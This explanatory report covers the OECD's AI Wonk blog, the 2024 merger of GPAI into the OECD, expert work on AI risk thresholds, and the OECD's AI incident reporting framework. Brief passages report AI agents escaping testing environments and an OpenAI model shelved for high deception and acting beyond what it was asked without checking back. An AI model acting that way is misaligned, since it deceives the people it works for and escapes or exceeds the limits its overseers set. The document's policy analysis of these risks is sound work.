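# The OECD's AI Wonk blog in 2024 and 2025, after the merger with the Global Partnership on AI

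## The blog and the merger of GPAI with the OECD

The AI Wonk is the blog of OECD.AI, the website on which the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) publishes its work on artificial intelligence. The OECD is an intergovernmental organisation in Paris with 38 member countries, most of them rich democracies. It produces statistics and comparative studies. It cannot pass laws, but its members negotiate non-binding standards, which each country decides whether to apply.

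The OECD's standard for AI is the OECD AI Principles, a recommendation that members adopted in May 2019 and updated in May 2024. Under the principles, people who build and run AI systems should respect human rights and democratic values, be open about how the systems work, keep them secure and safe, and take responsibility for the results. The document also contains five recommendations for governments. The G20 based its own AI principles on the OECD's in June 2019.

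OECD.AI followed in February 2020. According to *OECD.AI Policy Observatory launch brings experts together*, one of the blog's early posts, the OECD opened the site at the first meeting of its Network of Experts on AI (ONE AI), an informal advisory group of policy, technical and business people. The post also mentions that some OECD countries had asked the organisation to host the secretariat of another new body, the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), which merged with the OECD four years later.

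### How the blog works

OECD staff, outside experts who advise the organisation, and guests write the posts. A disclaimer on the front page, *The AI Wonk Blog*, and on the posts states that the opinions are "solely those of the authors" and are not necessarily the official views of the OECD, GPAI or their member countries.

The posts fall into a few kinds, and most take less than ten minutes to read. Some ask for comments. In 2024, for example, the OECD invited public views on the thresholds above which developers of advanced AI would have to take extra safety measures. Others present a longer document. A March 2024 post explained how OECD countries had agreed to define an AI system, which the OECD also covered in a formal memorandum that year. Staff also write up meetings. *More partnerships, more insights, better tools* (2025), the blog's review of 2024, covers a ministers' meeting in Belgrade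 and a conference on AI and work with sessions on AI incidents and AI agents. Guest articles argue a case. One from March 2025 urged Europe's policymakers to deal with the imbalances that AI providers face. The blog also publishes companies' views. *HAIP is transforming transparency from a compliance burden to a competitive advantage* (2026) gives the software company Salesforce's view of the Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) reporting framework, a voluntary scheme under which developers of advanced AI report how they manage risks.

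The blog published 47 posts in 2024, a little under one a week. The OECD.AI team counted 1.7 million visitors that year, but that figure covers the whole site, including its databases and dashboards, so it is a poor measure of how many people read any one post.

### Why GPAI merged

GPAI began as a Franco-Canadian plan for an International Panel on AI, modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). Andrew Wyckoff recounts the early history in a Brookings commentary, *A new institution for governing AI?* (2024). Every G7 government except the United States backed the plan at the Biarritz summit in 2019. The United States agreed to back it in 2020, partly to shape the new body and partly to build a coalition that would isolate China. The word "panel" was dropped because the Trump administration wanted no echo of the IPCC. The United States also favoured putting the secretariat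 at the OECD, close to its existing AI work. GPAI started on 15 June 2020 with 15 founding members, listed in the OECD's database entry, *Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI)* (2026), as fourteen countries and the European Union.

The hosting arrangement eventually forced a decision, because it rested on a memorandum between Canada, France and the OECD that ran only to December 2023. GPAI's members spent 2023 negotiating a replacement, but the talks failed. The concept note in which GPAI (2024) later set out the merger gives no reason for the failure. Members then agreed on a six-month extension, to 30 June 2024. A working group that began with 18 of them met five times between January and May.

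On 7 March 2024 the working group presented two options to GPAI's Executive Council. GPAI could keep its governance and find a secretariat outside the OECD, or it could form a new joint body with the OECD and keep the GPAI name. Neither option let GPAI remain an independent partnership with its secretariat at the OECD. The Executive Council chose the joint body the same day and asked the group to preserve GPAI's identity, include more countries, make sure the new body served its members, and keep the experts involved.

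Even then, the merger only narrowly went ahead. The Executive Council approved the terms on 4 June, subject to clearer wording on the role of GPAI's expert centres. One member then wanted further assurances about equality between members and control of the budget. The final text went to ministers on 26 June. They had until 28 June to object, two days before the hosting arrangement was due to expire, and silence counted as consent.

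Ministers announced the merger in New Delhi on 3–4 July. In their declaration, GPAI (2024) described "a renewed vision" and an integrated partnership of all OECD and GPAI countries. The OECD (2024) counted 44 such countries across six continents. The new body's working-level assembly first met in Paris on 12–13 November, according to a participant's account in Emerj's *GPAI and OECD AI Groups Merge* (2024). Serbia and the Slovak Republic co-chaired the ministerial meeting in Belgrade on 3–4 December, where GPAI (2024) issued its first declaration as a merged body.

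So much for the sequence. For the underlying causes, Wyckoff's commentary offers the fullest public account, and he finds three.

The first is structure. Canada and France had wanted an institution they would lead, and they set up centres in Montreal and Paris to oversee the expert working groups. In effect, the two countries ran all the substantive work, so the other members saw little reason to treat GPAI as theirs.

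Money made this worse. A government can pay dues to an international organisation fairly easily, but it can hardly send money to another government's research centre. GPAI had also attracted members by suggesting that contributions would be minimal, voluntary or in kind. Staff came and went as a result. Wyckoff puts the minimum for a new international body at five to seven million dollars a year, guaranteed for five years. The concept note allows a rough comparison: members' contributions to the secretariat stood at EUR 54 000 each, so if all 29 members of 2024 paid, the total came to under EUR 1.6 million. (The centres had separate national funding, so this understates what GPAI as a whole had to spend.)

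Wyckoff thinks the confusion over GPAI's mission did the most damage. Experts joined believing they would recommend policy, but the United States and some large European countries held from the start that governments should make policy at places like the OECD and the European Commission, and that GPAI should supply practical tools. The experts grew frustrated and produced little of use. Meanwhile, ONE AI was helping the OECD define AI, classify AI systems and track incidents, and experts who wanted results gradually moved to ONE AI.

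Brookings' profile of *Andrew Wyckoff* describes him as the OECD's former director for science, technology and innovation, whose directorate developed the AI Principles and hosted GPAI. The *Andrew Wyckoff* page on OECD.AI dates his retirement to July 2023 and lists him as a contributor to the AI Wonk. He therefore had a close view of GPAI's troubles, but also a reason to place them in Paris and Montreal and to see his old employer as the solution. The concept note supports parts of his account. It confirms the failed hosting talks, and its terms read like a response to his complaint about structure, since they let the centres take part without a vote. His claim that the OECD's better record drew experts away from GPAI rests mostly on his word.

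### What the members agreed to

The merged body has three governing organs and a pool of advisers. Ministers meet as the Council, in principle once a year, to set direction and endorse results. The Plenary brings together officials from all member countries at least twice a year. It decides the work programme, admits new members and approves reports, always by consensus. A smaller Steering Group prepares the Plenary's work but cannot make decisions. Business, trade unions, civil society, the technical community and the expert centres (a third centre had opened in Tokyo) may speak in the Plenary but cannot vote.

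The advisers form the expert community, which GPAI and the OECD planned to create by merging GPAI's Multistakeholder Experts Group with ONE AI. According to a footnote in the concept note, GPAI's working groups covered responsible AI, data governance, the future of work, and innovation and commercialisation. The OECD's groups covered AI futures, AI incidents, risk and accountability, data and privacy, compute and climate, and an index of national AI policies. The blog's later posts on future risks and incident reporting therefore grew out of OECD groups that predated the merger. GPAI added more governments to consider the results.

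The secretariat, which is based at the OECD, drafts an outline of each report with the relevant experts. The Steering Group comments on the outline, followed by the Plenary. The secretariat then writes the full text with the experts and submits it to the Plenary, which may ask for changes or approve and "declassify" it, the OECD's term for clearing a document for release. The report appears with both the OECD and GPAI logos only after this approval. Experts can publish outside this programme under a separate, affiliated brand, after members have had three weeks to comment.

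The disclaimer matters because the concept note has no comparable procedure for blog posts. When a post summarises a report that the Plenary has approved, governments back the report, but anything the post adds, such as bolder phrasing or a recommendation, has only the backing of the post's authors.

"Equal footing" is the phrase that recurs most often in the documents, and it may be the one the non-OECD countries insisted on most. GPAI defined it as "no distinctions or disparities between members in any aspect of the operation" of the partnership. That covers the work programme, the admission of new members and all decisions. The OECD also promised to open secretariat jobs to nationals of every member. Under a consensus rule, Senegal can hold up a report as effectively as the United States can.

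Members are less equal in funding and budget decisions. At the start, six of the 44 countries were not OECD members: Argentina, Brazil, India, Senegal, Serbia and Singapore. Each owes an annual fee of EUR 20 000, well below the old contribution, for a combined EUR 120 000. The OECD's core budget covers nearly all the rest. The partnership approves its own budget, but that budget then forms part of the OECD's, which OECD members adopt, and the partnership operates under the OECD's rules of procedure.

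### Partnership or absorption?

Wyckoff expected the combination to be "much stronger than the two individual parts", and the OECD's *Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence* page justified it by citing the risk of "overlapping or divergent" initiatives around the world. GPAI's own declarations support a less flattering view of the merger. On 13 December 2023, after the hosting talks had failed, ministers promised in GPAI's *2023 Ministerial Declaration* (2023) to strengthen the partnership's "independent and unique identity". Less than seven months later, the same ministers recalled that promise in the New Delhi declaration and announced the merger three paragraphs later.

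Governments described the outcome differently. The Australian Government, a member of both bodies, said the declaration affirmed support for integrating GPAI "into the OECD structure". In India, which held the chair, Firstpost's *US, France, Canada, UK, Korea, and others back India's bid* (2024) presented the change as an Indian effort to expand GPAI and make it the leading authority on AI regulation, with more countries from the Global South and a total of 65 by the following February.

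The Australian wording is more accurate on finance, staff and procedure. GPAI stopped being an independent organisation, although it kept its name and its non-OECD members kept real influence over the work.

*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2020), a paper from the month before GPAI's launch, warned that OECD.AI could become the undisputed centre of global AI policy only if it found a way to represent the whole international community. The six extra countries bring it only slightly closer to that, and countries such as China are still outside.

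*Network architecture for global AI policy* (Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues, 2025), which Wyckoff co-wrote, raises a more awkward objection. It calls efforts to consolidate international AI governance "premature" and defends a loose network of many forums. This doesn't flatly contradict his praise for the merger, because the paper argues against a central world authority like the International Atomic Energy Agency, and the merged GPAI remains one forum among many. But the paper also counts duplication as a strength, because parallel efforts act as experiments and some can fail without bringing down the rest. GPAI's concept note promised less duplication as one of the benefits of the merger.

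### The partnership and the blog in late 2026

The merged body has grown slowly. Malta and Saudi Arabia joined in February 2026, when ministers met in New Delhi with Singapore and Korea as co-chairs, bringing the membership to 46 countries and the European Union, far short of the 65 in the Indian press report. The co-chairs' summary of the meeting (GPAI, 2026) listed the priorities as tracking national policies, live data on computing capacity and investment, the Hiroshima reporting framework, AI agents, and a policy toolkit for countries beyond its membership. According to the OECD's page *About our work, partnerships and governance*, the expert community has over 500 people. New members must adhere to the AI Principles and pay the same EUR 20 000 a year.

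The blog took much longer to reflect the merger. As late as mid-October 2026, more than two years after ministers had agreed to fold ONE AI into a joint expert community, its front page, then titled *The AI Wonk*, described it as a space for ONE AI and guest contributors. The page carried the motto "Not all intelligence is artificial" and presented the blog as "an ongoing conversation about the OECD AI Principles". By 26 November the motto and the reference to ONE AI had been removed. In the new description, "OECD experts and guest contributors" explore AI developments, research and policy debates for policymakers, practitioners and the wider public. GPAI appears only in the disclaimer, not in either description.

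Outside authors still publish on the blog. *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?* (Régis, Tiedrich and Bérubé, 4 December 2026) presents a guide that three researchers wrote with support from Mila, the Montreal AI institute. The post opens with recent cases of AI agents escaping their testing environments, and argues that governments that cannot estimate the odds of such harms should work to reduce society's vulnerability to them.

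## Future risks and thresholds for advanced AI

Much of the blog's writing on future risks came from the Expert Group on AI Futures, which the OECD set up a year before the merger with GPAI. Its co-chairs are Francesca Rossi, who leads IBM's work on AI ethics; Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley; and Michael Schönstein, who heads digital policy at the German Federal Chancellery. In the OECD's announcement of the group, they wrote that expert opinion on AI's future ran from "a golden age of humanity to an extinction-level risk". They recruited members from across that range.

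### How the group chose its risks

Because its members disagreed so much, the group used scores to set its priorities. OECD staff and members drew up 131 possible benefits, risks and policies. From August 2023, members rated each from 0 to 10 on two scales, described in a summary of the group's second meeting (OECD, 2024). "Importance" combined the size of an effect with its probability. "Actionability" meant how much a group of like-minded countries could achieve over the next 10 to 20 years, assuming they had the political will. Staff also calculated the variance of the scores, because a middling average could reflect either agreement or disagreement.

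Members worried that a low actionability score could be mistaken for a low priority, when it only means that governments would struggle to do much. Some also suspected that people favour what they already know. On that view, AI safety scored well partly because it is easy to grasp, and the same bias may have lifted risks above benefits. The scores are best read as a careful record of what several dozen well-informed people worried about, rather than as estimates of how likely those outcomes are.

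By June 2024 the group had more than 65 members and a list of 21 benefits, 38 risks and 66 policy options, according to OECD (2024). The OECD's *Assessing potential future artificial intelligence risks, benefits and policy imperatives*, which followed in November, kept ten of each. Most of the ten risks, such as cyberattacks, disinformation and surveillance, were already familiar to governments. Three others are closer to the concerns of AI safety researchers: misaligned objectives, competitive races and concentration of power. *AI’s potential futures*, the blog's summary of the report, briefly describes each.

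Misaligned objectives arise because it is hard to specify what people want precisely enough for a machine to pursue it. The summary's example is a recruitment system that learns from past hiring decisions and repeats their discrimination. It then mentions "possible catastrophic consequences" as systems become more autonomous, without explaining how biased hiring leads to catastrophe. Disagreement within the group may explain the gap. At the June meeting, several members wanted dedicated work on artificial general intelligence (machines that match or exceed human intelligence across a broad range of contexts) and on the danger of humans losing control of it. Others thought the subject already got too much attention, and one said that big technology companies often drive the discussion to attract funding. Both camps could accept the policy matched to this risk, which is public funding for safety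 research, including ways to see inside models and test them for dangerous capabilities.

In a race to develop advanced AI, a company or country that fears falling behind may cut its testing short, even if it would prefer that everyone tested properly. The OECD proposes that governments agree on global safety standards, so that no developer gains by skipping them.

A few companies in a few countries control most advanced AI and the computing infrastructure behind it. Some experts fear that these companies could turn market control into political power, which in the worst case could lead to mass surveillance or authoritarian rule. To address this concentration of power, the OECD recommends competition policy, stronger regulators and technology that is available to everyone.

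The second and third remedies are in tension. Large firms can absorb the cost of strict safety standards more easily than small ones, and tight control over dangerous models leaves fewer people able to build them. In September 2023, members had converged on both controlling dangerous models and limiting concentrations of power. The blog's summary recommends both but doesn't indicate which should take priority.

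### Four kinds of threshold

At the June 2024 meeting, some members proposed a study of thresholds for identifying dangerous models, which is necessary for controlling them. One member suggested surveying outside experts, especially in academia and civil society, because governments already hear from companies regularly. On 26 July, the OECD used its blog to open a public consultation, which closed on 1 October after an extension.

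The consultation followed from the AI Seoul Summit that May, where 27 countries and 16 companies had committed to setting thresholds. Nobody had settled what those thresholds should measure, so the OECD's *Public consultation on risk thresholds for advanced AI systems* invited views on whether limits based on computing power were appropriate, what other kinds would be valuable, how governments or companies should set and measure them, and what should happen to a system that exceeded one. The post also reported that some people considered the existing compute figures "somewhat arbitrary".

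The post used "risk threshold" for all of these limits. The survey that accompanied the consultation separated them. Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, define a threshold as a point fixed in advance above which additional safety measures are necessary, and distinguish four main types:

- A **training compute threshold** is an amount of calculation used to train a model, usually counted in floating point operations (FLOP).
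- A **capability threshold** pairs something a model can do with the safeguards that would be adequate for it.
- A **red line** is a capability that is unacceptable whatever the safeguards.
- A **risk threshold** is a limit on the probability and severity of harm.

(The November report also recommended "red lines", but there the term meant uses of AI that governments should ban. In the survey it means things a model must not be able to do.)

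The four types measure different things, so they can lead to different conclusions about the same model. For example, a company might train a model with 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and tests might show that the model can carry out a damaging cyberattack without human help.

Under a compute threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, the model would receive no scrutiny because it falls 20% short. The company may have needed less compute because it used cleaner data.

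A model that reaches a capability threshold can still be released if the company has put in place the safeguards its rules require for that capability. These might include strong protection against theft, monitoring of users and a filter on requests.

At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, Western and Chinese scientists proposed a red line against AI models that can autonomously carry out cyberattacks causing serious financial losses. The line would prohibit a model with this ability even if it had a filter, because a filter does not remove the ability.

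Suppose the risk threshold is a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of an attack that causes a billion dollars of damage. The company expects 50 criminal groups to try, and gives each a one in a million chance of getting past the safeguards and carrying out the attack. The total is about 1 in 20,000, so the model passes. But if each group's chance is really 1 in 100,000, the total is about 1 in 2,000, five times the threshold, so whether the same model passes depends on the company's guess about the criminals.

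The example also shows why people are tempted to use compute even though it is a crude measure. Of the four quantities, the FLOP count is the easiest to determine, and a developer can estimate it before training starts. The risk figure is closest to what governments care about, but it is also the easiest for a company to adjust in its own favor.

### What the experts agreed on

Schuett and his co-authors, several of them from the OECD, ran the survey from mid-September to mid-October 2024. They invited 379 experts and 166 took part. Respondents rated 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). These are some of the average scores:

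| Statement, in shortened form | Mean |
|---|---|
| Outside parties should be able to verify whether a model exceeds a threshold | 1.56 |
| Nobody should use compute alone to decide that a system poses unacceptable risks | 1.20 |
| Some thresholds should be defined by training compute | 0.28 |
| Risk estimates are too unreliable for a strict rule, such as no deployment above a risk threshold | 0.00 |
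| Governments alone should set thresholds | −0.42 |
| AI companies alone should set thresholds | −1.43 |

The top and bottom rows, the highest and lowest scores in the whole survey, both reflect respondents' distrust of companies assessing themselves. Respondents agreed almost as strongly that conflicts of interest can affect how thresholds are set (1.54) and that companies may downplay risks to stay below them (1.44). Governments acting alone scored higher than companies but still below zero. Respondents preferred a panel of governments, companies, academics, civil society and affected people (1.08). This is roughly how the merged GPAI consults, so the preference is unsurprising among people who advise it.

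The statement on compute thresholds averaged 0.28, which reflects disagreement rather than indifference, as it divided respondents more than any other. The equivalent statements for capability thresholds, risk thresholds and red lines all averaged above 1. Respondents gave stronger support to a limited use of compute, scoring it 0.68 as a way to pick out models for further scrutiny, such as detailed testing.

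Respondents differed by employer even on that modest role, with people in the private sector averaging −0.167 and people elsewhere 0.788. One obvious explanation is self-interest, since companies would have to do the extra testing and reporting. Another is that people who build models see first-hand how quickly developers learn to get the same performance from less compute, which is a good reason to distrust a fixed threshold. The survey can't separate the two explanations, and the private-sector group was small, at 21.6% of those who gave their background, or about 25 people if everyone who finished the survey answered that question.

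The statement opposed a strict rule against deployment because nobody can yet estimate these risks reliably. The average of 0.00 means that respondents as a group neither accepted nor rejected that argument. They agreed that the lack of reliable methods makes risk thresholds hard to set and evaluate (1.23), and that such thresholds should inform deployment decisions (1.22). Overall, respondents favoured using risk estimates as one input to a decision, but their answers leave open whether a high risk estimate should be enough to rule out deployment.

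The consultation, which drew 45 participants, had similar results. Twenty-five called compute an imperfect proxy for risk, and 26 wanted compute thresholds used only alongside other kinds. Three thought compute was enough by itself, and four strongly opposed using it. Participants also proposed thresholds unrelated to a model's properties, such as how many people use a system and for what. The four-type scheme lacks such thresholds, which matters because a mediocre model used for hospital triage can do more harm than a highly capable one in a laboratory.

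The term "public" fits this group only loosely, however, because the participants included Rossi, one of the co-chairs on whose behalf the OECD had launched the consultation, and at least three people who also took the survey. Some replies contained little to analyse. ACT | The App Association, a trade association of small technology companies, urged the OECD in *Comments of ACT* to align with its own AI principles and a framework it had written for healthcare, but offered no view on compute.

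The survey has a similar selection problem. The OECD's own expert network supplied 268 of the 379 invitees, and more than 60% of the respondents who gave a location lived in the United States, the United Kingdom or France. Every question was optional, and the number of answers fell from about 160 at the start to under 120 at the end.

A more serious limitation is that the survey never asked whether thresholds are a good idea, and Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that it may have implied they are. Someone who opposes thresholds could still agree that any thresholds should be verifiable. High scores are therefore useful to governments designing thresholds, but they are weak evidence that governments should adopt them.

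Members of the expert group who saw preliminary results on 14 November 2024 suggested that a threshold makes sense where risk rises substantially above some value, and gave speed limits as an example (OECD, 2025). The example arguably supports a looser test, because the danger of driving rises smoothly with speed and doesn't jump at 50 kilometres an hour. A speed limit works because drivers can see their speed, police can measure it and everyone knows the limit in advance. An AI threshold could likewise be useful without marking a sudden rise in risk, provided that outsiders can check it. Compute thresholds come closest to meeting this test, and risk thresholds are the furthest from it.

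Some members also distinguished between how dangerous a system is, which can be studied, and how much danger a society should accept, which is a value judgement that technical experts have no special authority to make. A single number tends to merge the two questions.

### The argument over one in a billion

Both questions came up again at the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, where the OECD and the UK's AI Security Institute brought AI developers and the EU AI Office together with people from the nuclear and aviation industries. The OECD's account on the blog, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, concentrates on whether AI could adopt a standard like aviation's. The US Federal Aviation Administration allows a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour for failures that would prevent an aircraft from flying on and landing safely.

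Participants gave two reasons why AI could not yet have such a figure. Advanced systems are new and keep changing, so there are few past incidents to learn from. They are also general-purpose, so nobody can list everything they might be used for. Others disputed the first reason, noting that people started discussing thresholds for the nuclear industry when it was still new.

The reply is good but limited. It shows that a government can choose a target before it has much data. If regulators had waited for a long record of nuclear accidents, the limits would have come too late to prevent those accidents.

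Engineers check whether an aircraft meets the aviation target by calculating from the failure rates of its parts, because flying one aircraft until it failed would take about a billion hours, or 114,000 years. If three independent units each fail once in a thousand hours, all three will fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours. The same method works for a reactor, whose pumps, valves and sensors also have failure rates that engineers can measure. A language model has billions of learned numbers and no equivalent list of parts, and many of the harms people fear depend on what a user decides to do with it. So the second reason, generality, holds up better against the nuclear comparison than the first.

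The survey respondents were also undecided about risk thresholds for AI. They mildly agreed that these should draw on thresholds in other safety-critical industries (0.61), and agreed slightly more that those industries' thresholds might not apply to AI (0.82).

The developers at the summit had mostly avoided the problem by setting capability thresholds, which they can test. Their safety frameworks tend to cover the same areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cybersecurity, and AI autonomy. Participants warned of groupthink, which matters because the thresholds won't cover a harm that none of the companies has chosen to test for.

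### Thresholds in law and in companies

Legislators have preferred thresholds based on training compute. The EU AI Act uses 10²⁵ operations to identify general-purpose models with systemic risks, while a 2023 US executive order, since rescinded, imposed requirements above 10²⁶. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations therefore exceeded the EU threshold but not the US one, which lends some support to the complaint that the numbers are arbitrary. California's governor vetoed the bill that the OECD's consultation post had mentioned, but the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which he signed in September 2025, also uses 10²⁶. These laws conflict less with the survey than the score of 0.28 suggests, because they use compute to decide which developers must report or test more and do not treat a large training run as proof of unacceptable risk.

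Companies decide what happens after the tests. By August 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all committed in their safety frameworks to hold back models whose capabilities exceeded what the available safeguards could handle. Whether a company would follow its own rules and give up a commercially important release was still largely a matter of speculation.

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) reported that the company had expected to put the model into ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex. Ray's *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026) reported that Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond what it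 was asked to do without checking back.

Researchers inside OpenAI raised concerns about a flagship product weeks before its launch, and the company acted on them. This is better evidence for company-set limits than any written commitment, though OpenAI also had reputational reasons to act. The Irish Times noted in *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had joined other industry leaders earlier that month in calling for slower AI development and stronger safety measures.

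The case also fits the concern behind the survey's highest score. OpenAI set the threshold, ran the tests and judged the result, and it confirmed the decision only after the Wall Street Journal had reported it. Outsiders could learn that the model had failed, but they could not have verified a pass in the same way. One publicly known refusal is little evidence of how often a company approves doubtful models.

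The reason for stopping the model also doesn't fit neatly into the four types of threshold. Jain described how the model tended to behave, whereas capability thresholds and red lines mostly concern what a model can do. The survey included a statement that capability thresholds should rely more on a model's inclinations as AI improves, but it was one of 98. Most models that can deceive people will never be a problem if they rarely do so, and a limit on the capability alone would treat them the same as Astra.

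A company can keep using a model internally after deciding not to release it, and a threshold that applies only at release does not cover that use. Ray reported that Jain said OpenAI wanted its models to be safe both inside the company and in customers' hands.

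## A common way to report AI incidents

Thresholds are supposed to prevent harm, but governments also need to learn from the harm that happens anyway. They can learn from each other's cases only if they record them in comparable ways. The OECD started with definitions in *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024), which drew on a review of more than 30 standards, laws and other frameworks.

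An **AI incident** is an event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads directly or indirectly to harm. Four kinds of harm count: injury to people's health; disruption of critical infrastructure; violations of human rights, or of laws protecting fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights; and damage to property, communities or the environment. A **serious AI incident** involves a death or a severe form of one of these harms. An **AI hazard** is an event that could plausibly lead to an incident.

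These definitions are broad. "Use" includes misuse, so a scam counts even if the software worked as its makers intended. Psychological harm counts as harm to health, and financial loss as harm to property. A developer can cause an incident before anyone uses its model, for example by infringing copyright during training. Each country may decide which incidents are serious.

The OECD classes near misses as hazards rather than incidents. *AI Incidents* (Dixon and Frase, 2025), a brief for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, gives the example of a driverless car that runs a stop sign at an empty junction and hits nobody. Dixon and Frase adopt the OECD's definition of an incident but object to putting near misses under hazards, because a hazard can also be a mere condition, such as a fleet of cars whose vision software is poor at recognising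 stop signs but has yet to miss one. A near miss happens at a particular time and place, so an investigator can ask both what went wrong and what prevented the harm. Dixon and Frase would require companies to report near misses but keep hazard reporting voluntary, which a law could not do if it used the OECD's single category for both.

### How AIM finds incidents

The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM) searches news articles for AI incidents and hazards. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, it gets the articles from Event Registry, which processes over 150,000 a day and groups those about the same occurrence into an "event". About 1,000 events a day concern AI. A small language model, GPT-4o mini, discards those that seem irrelevant, and a larger one, GPT-4o, labels the rest as incidents, hazards or unrelated.

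The models then classify each article separately, and the majority label can replace the first one. For example, an event first labelled an incident becomes a hazard if two of its three articles describe a hazard. Another model, o3-mini, uses three articles from different outlets to write a summary and fill in details such as the country and type of harm. Finally, the system compares the summary with the ten most similar entries already in AIM and merges any that describe the same event.

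The OECD gives two figures for the number of incidents found each day, about 10 and about 30. The Anti-Corruption Report's *From CEO Deepfakes to AI Slop, AI Incident Tracking Ramps Up* put the average at roughly 330 a month in 2025, which fits the lower figure. A results page that included a case from 5 December 2026 showed a total of about 19,660 entries.

Newer language models would probably sort the articles better, but they couldn't find incidents that no journalist has reported. The OECD accepts that AIM captures only a subset of incidents, and the missing ones are unlikely to be random. Journalists are likely to cover a fake video of a celebrity because it makes a good story, but they may not hear about a faulty model rejecting a loan application, since even the applicant may never learn that a model was involved.

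AIM can also overcount incidents. It adds articles to an event for four days, and the OECD warns that later articles are likely to appear as a separate event. A court case months after an arrest could therefore be counted as a second incident. Some entries describe trends rather than single events. The OECD's *Dramatic Surge in Deepfake AI Harms in 2025* (2025) is an AIM entry based on a year-end article, which reported that the volume of deepfakes had grown by nearly 900%, but it counts as one incident in the totals, just as a wrongful arrest does.

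Human editors can also skew which incidents are recorded. The AI Incident Database, a separate project, reviews public submissions by hand. One batch in 2026 contained a cluster of cases from Kosovo because an editor had looked closely at election coverage there. The project warned readers not to treat such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs (AI Incident Database, 2026).

The OECD's own analysis of AIM's data, *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (February 2026), needs the same caution. It sorts reports into 14 themes, including synthetic media, child safety, cyberattacks, privacy and health, and finds that some themes take up a growing share of coverage, some a shrinking share, and others rise and fall. A theme's share can shrink even when the number of reports about it grows. If a theme goes from 100 of 1,000 reports to 150 of 3,000, its share halves. The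 OECD also changed AIM's method in November 2024, replacing older machine learning with language models, and was still relabelling earlier entries in late 2026. Until it finishes, comparisons across the change partly reflect the new method.

### From 88 criteria to 29

The OECD responded to these gaps with a form that anyone could use to report an incident. In *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025) built the form from four existing systems: the OECD's framework for classifying AI systems, the AI Incident Database, the OECD's portal on product recalls, and AIM. They drew 88 possible criteria from these systems, sorted them into eight dimensions, and cut the number of criteria to 29.

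| Dimension | Criteria considered | Criteria kept |
|---|---|---|
| Incident metadata (title, date, country and so on) | 14 | 9 |
| Harm details | 17 | 4 |
| People and planet | 10 | 3 |
| Economic context | 11 | 4 |
| Data and input | 10 | 1 |
| AI model | 15 | 3 |
| Task and output | 5 | 2 |
| Other information | 6 | 3 |

Perset and colleagues included ten criteria because these appeared in at least three of the four systems. Three of those systems belong to the OECD, so a criterion could qualify by appearing only in the OECD's own systems. They chose the other 19 because they judged that these added relevant information, but the paper gives no rule for making that judgement.

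The technical dimensions lost the most criteria, with data, model and task together falling from 30 to six. That makes sense for a form that members of the public should be able to complete, but it limits what an engineer could learn from the responses.

Only seven of the 29 criteria are mandatory:

- title
- description of the incident
- how the AI system relates to the incident
- information about the submitter
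- supporting material
- severity
- type of harm

GPAI approved the paper on 13 December 2024. Before the merger, an OECD committee had approved the definitions the paper uses, so more governments have formally backed the framework than the definitions.

### A wrongful arrest on the form

The blog introduced the framework with real cases. In one of them, police arrested a man from Atlanta after facial recognition software wrongly matched him to a handbag thief in Louisiana. As the OECD's *From deepfake scams to biased AI* recounts, he spent ten days in jail and lost thousands of dollars. Investigators cleared him after noticing a mole on the real suspect's face. The post names neither the software nor the police force. A reader who tried to complete the form from that account would get roughly this far (asterisks mark mandatory fields):

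| Field | Answer from the public account | Who could add more |
|---|---|---|
| Title and description* | False match leads to wrongful arrest | The man, the police |
| Link to the AI system* | Direct cause, perhaps with overreliance by police | The police |
| Submitter* | The reader's own details | No one else needed |
| Supporting material* | The post and news reports | Courts, the police |
| Severity* | Incident, arguably serious | A national authority |
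| Harm type* | Human rights, economic | The man |
| Task of the system | Recognition | No one else needed |
| Name and version of the system | Blank | The police, the developer |
| Role of the training data and model | Blank | The developer |
| Level of autonomy | A guess | The police |
| Steps to reproduce the incident | Blank | The police and developer together |

Someone reporting an incident can complete all seven mandatory fields without naming the product. Two wrongful arrests caused by the same software in different states could then look unrelated, although one purpose of the framework is to identify high-risk systems.

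The answer about how the system relates to the incident is also partly a guess. If the software produced a list of weak matches and an officer picked one, the police need better procedures. If it returned one confident match, the developer may need to fix the software. Only the police and the developer have the records that would show which happened.

In another case in the post, fraudsters used deepfakes to impersonate Brad Pitt and persuaded a woman to hand over 830,000 euros. The fraudsters who used the AI system will not report the incident, and the developer may never learn that its tool was involved, so the victim, her bank and the police are better sources.

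### Voluntary or mandatory

Dixon and Frase argue that news reports and volunteers cannot supply enough of this missing information. They want governments to combine mandatory, voluntary and citizen reporting, and an independent agency to investigate what isn't apparent when a report comes in. Their mandatory form would require technical documentation of the system and the model, and would break severity down into factors such as duration, the number of people exposed and whether the harm is repairable. Though critical of the OECD's work, they call its list of harm types the most functional they examined, and Frase advised on both OECD papers.

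*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) compares incident reporting in nine American industries, including nuclear power, aviation and pharmaceuticals. Eight have systems that go beyond independent databases. Legally required reports often provide most of the information. By one estimate, mandatory reports from manufacturers make up 90% of those in the Food and Drug Administration's main database. A duty to report may also improve behaviour. In one study, laws requiring companies to report data breaches to state attorneys general reduced complaints of identity theft by about 10%.

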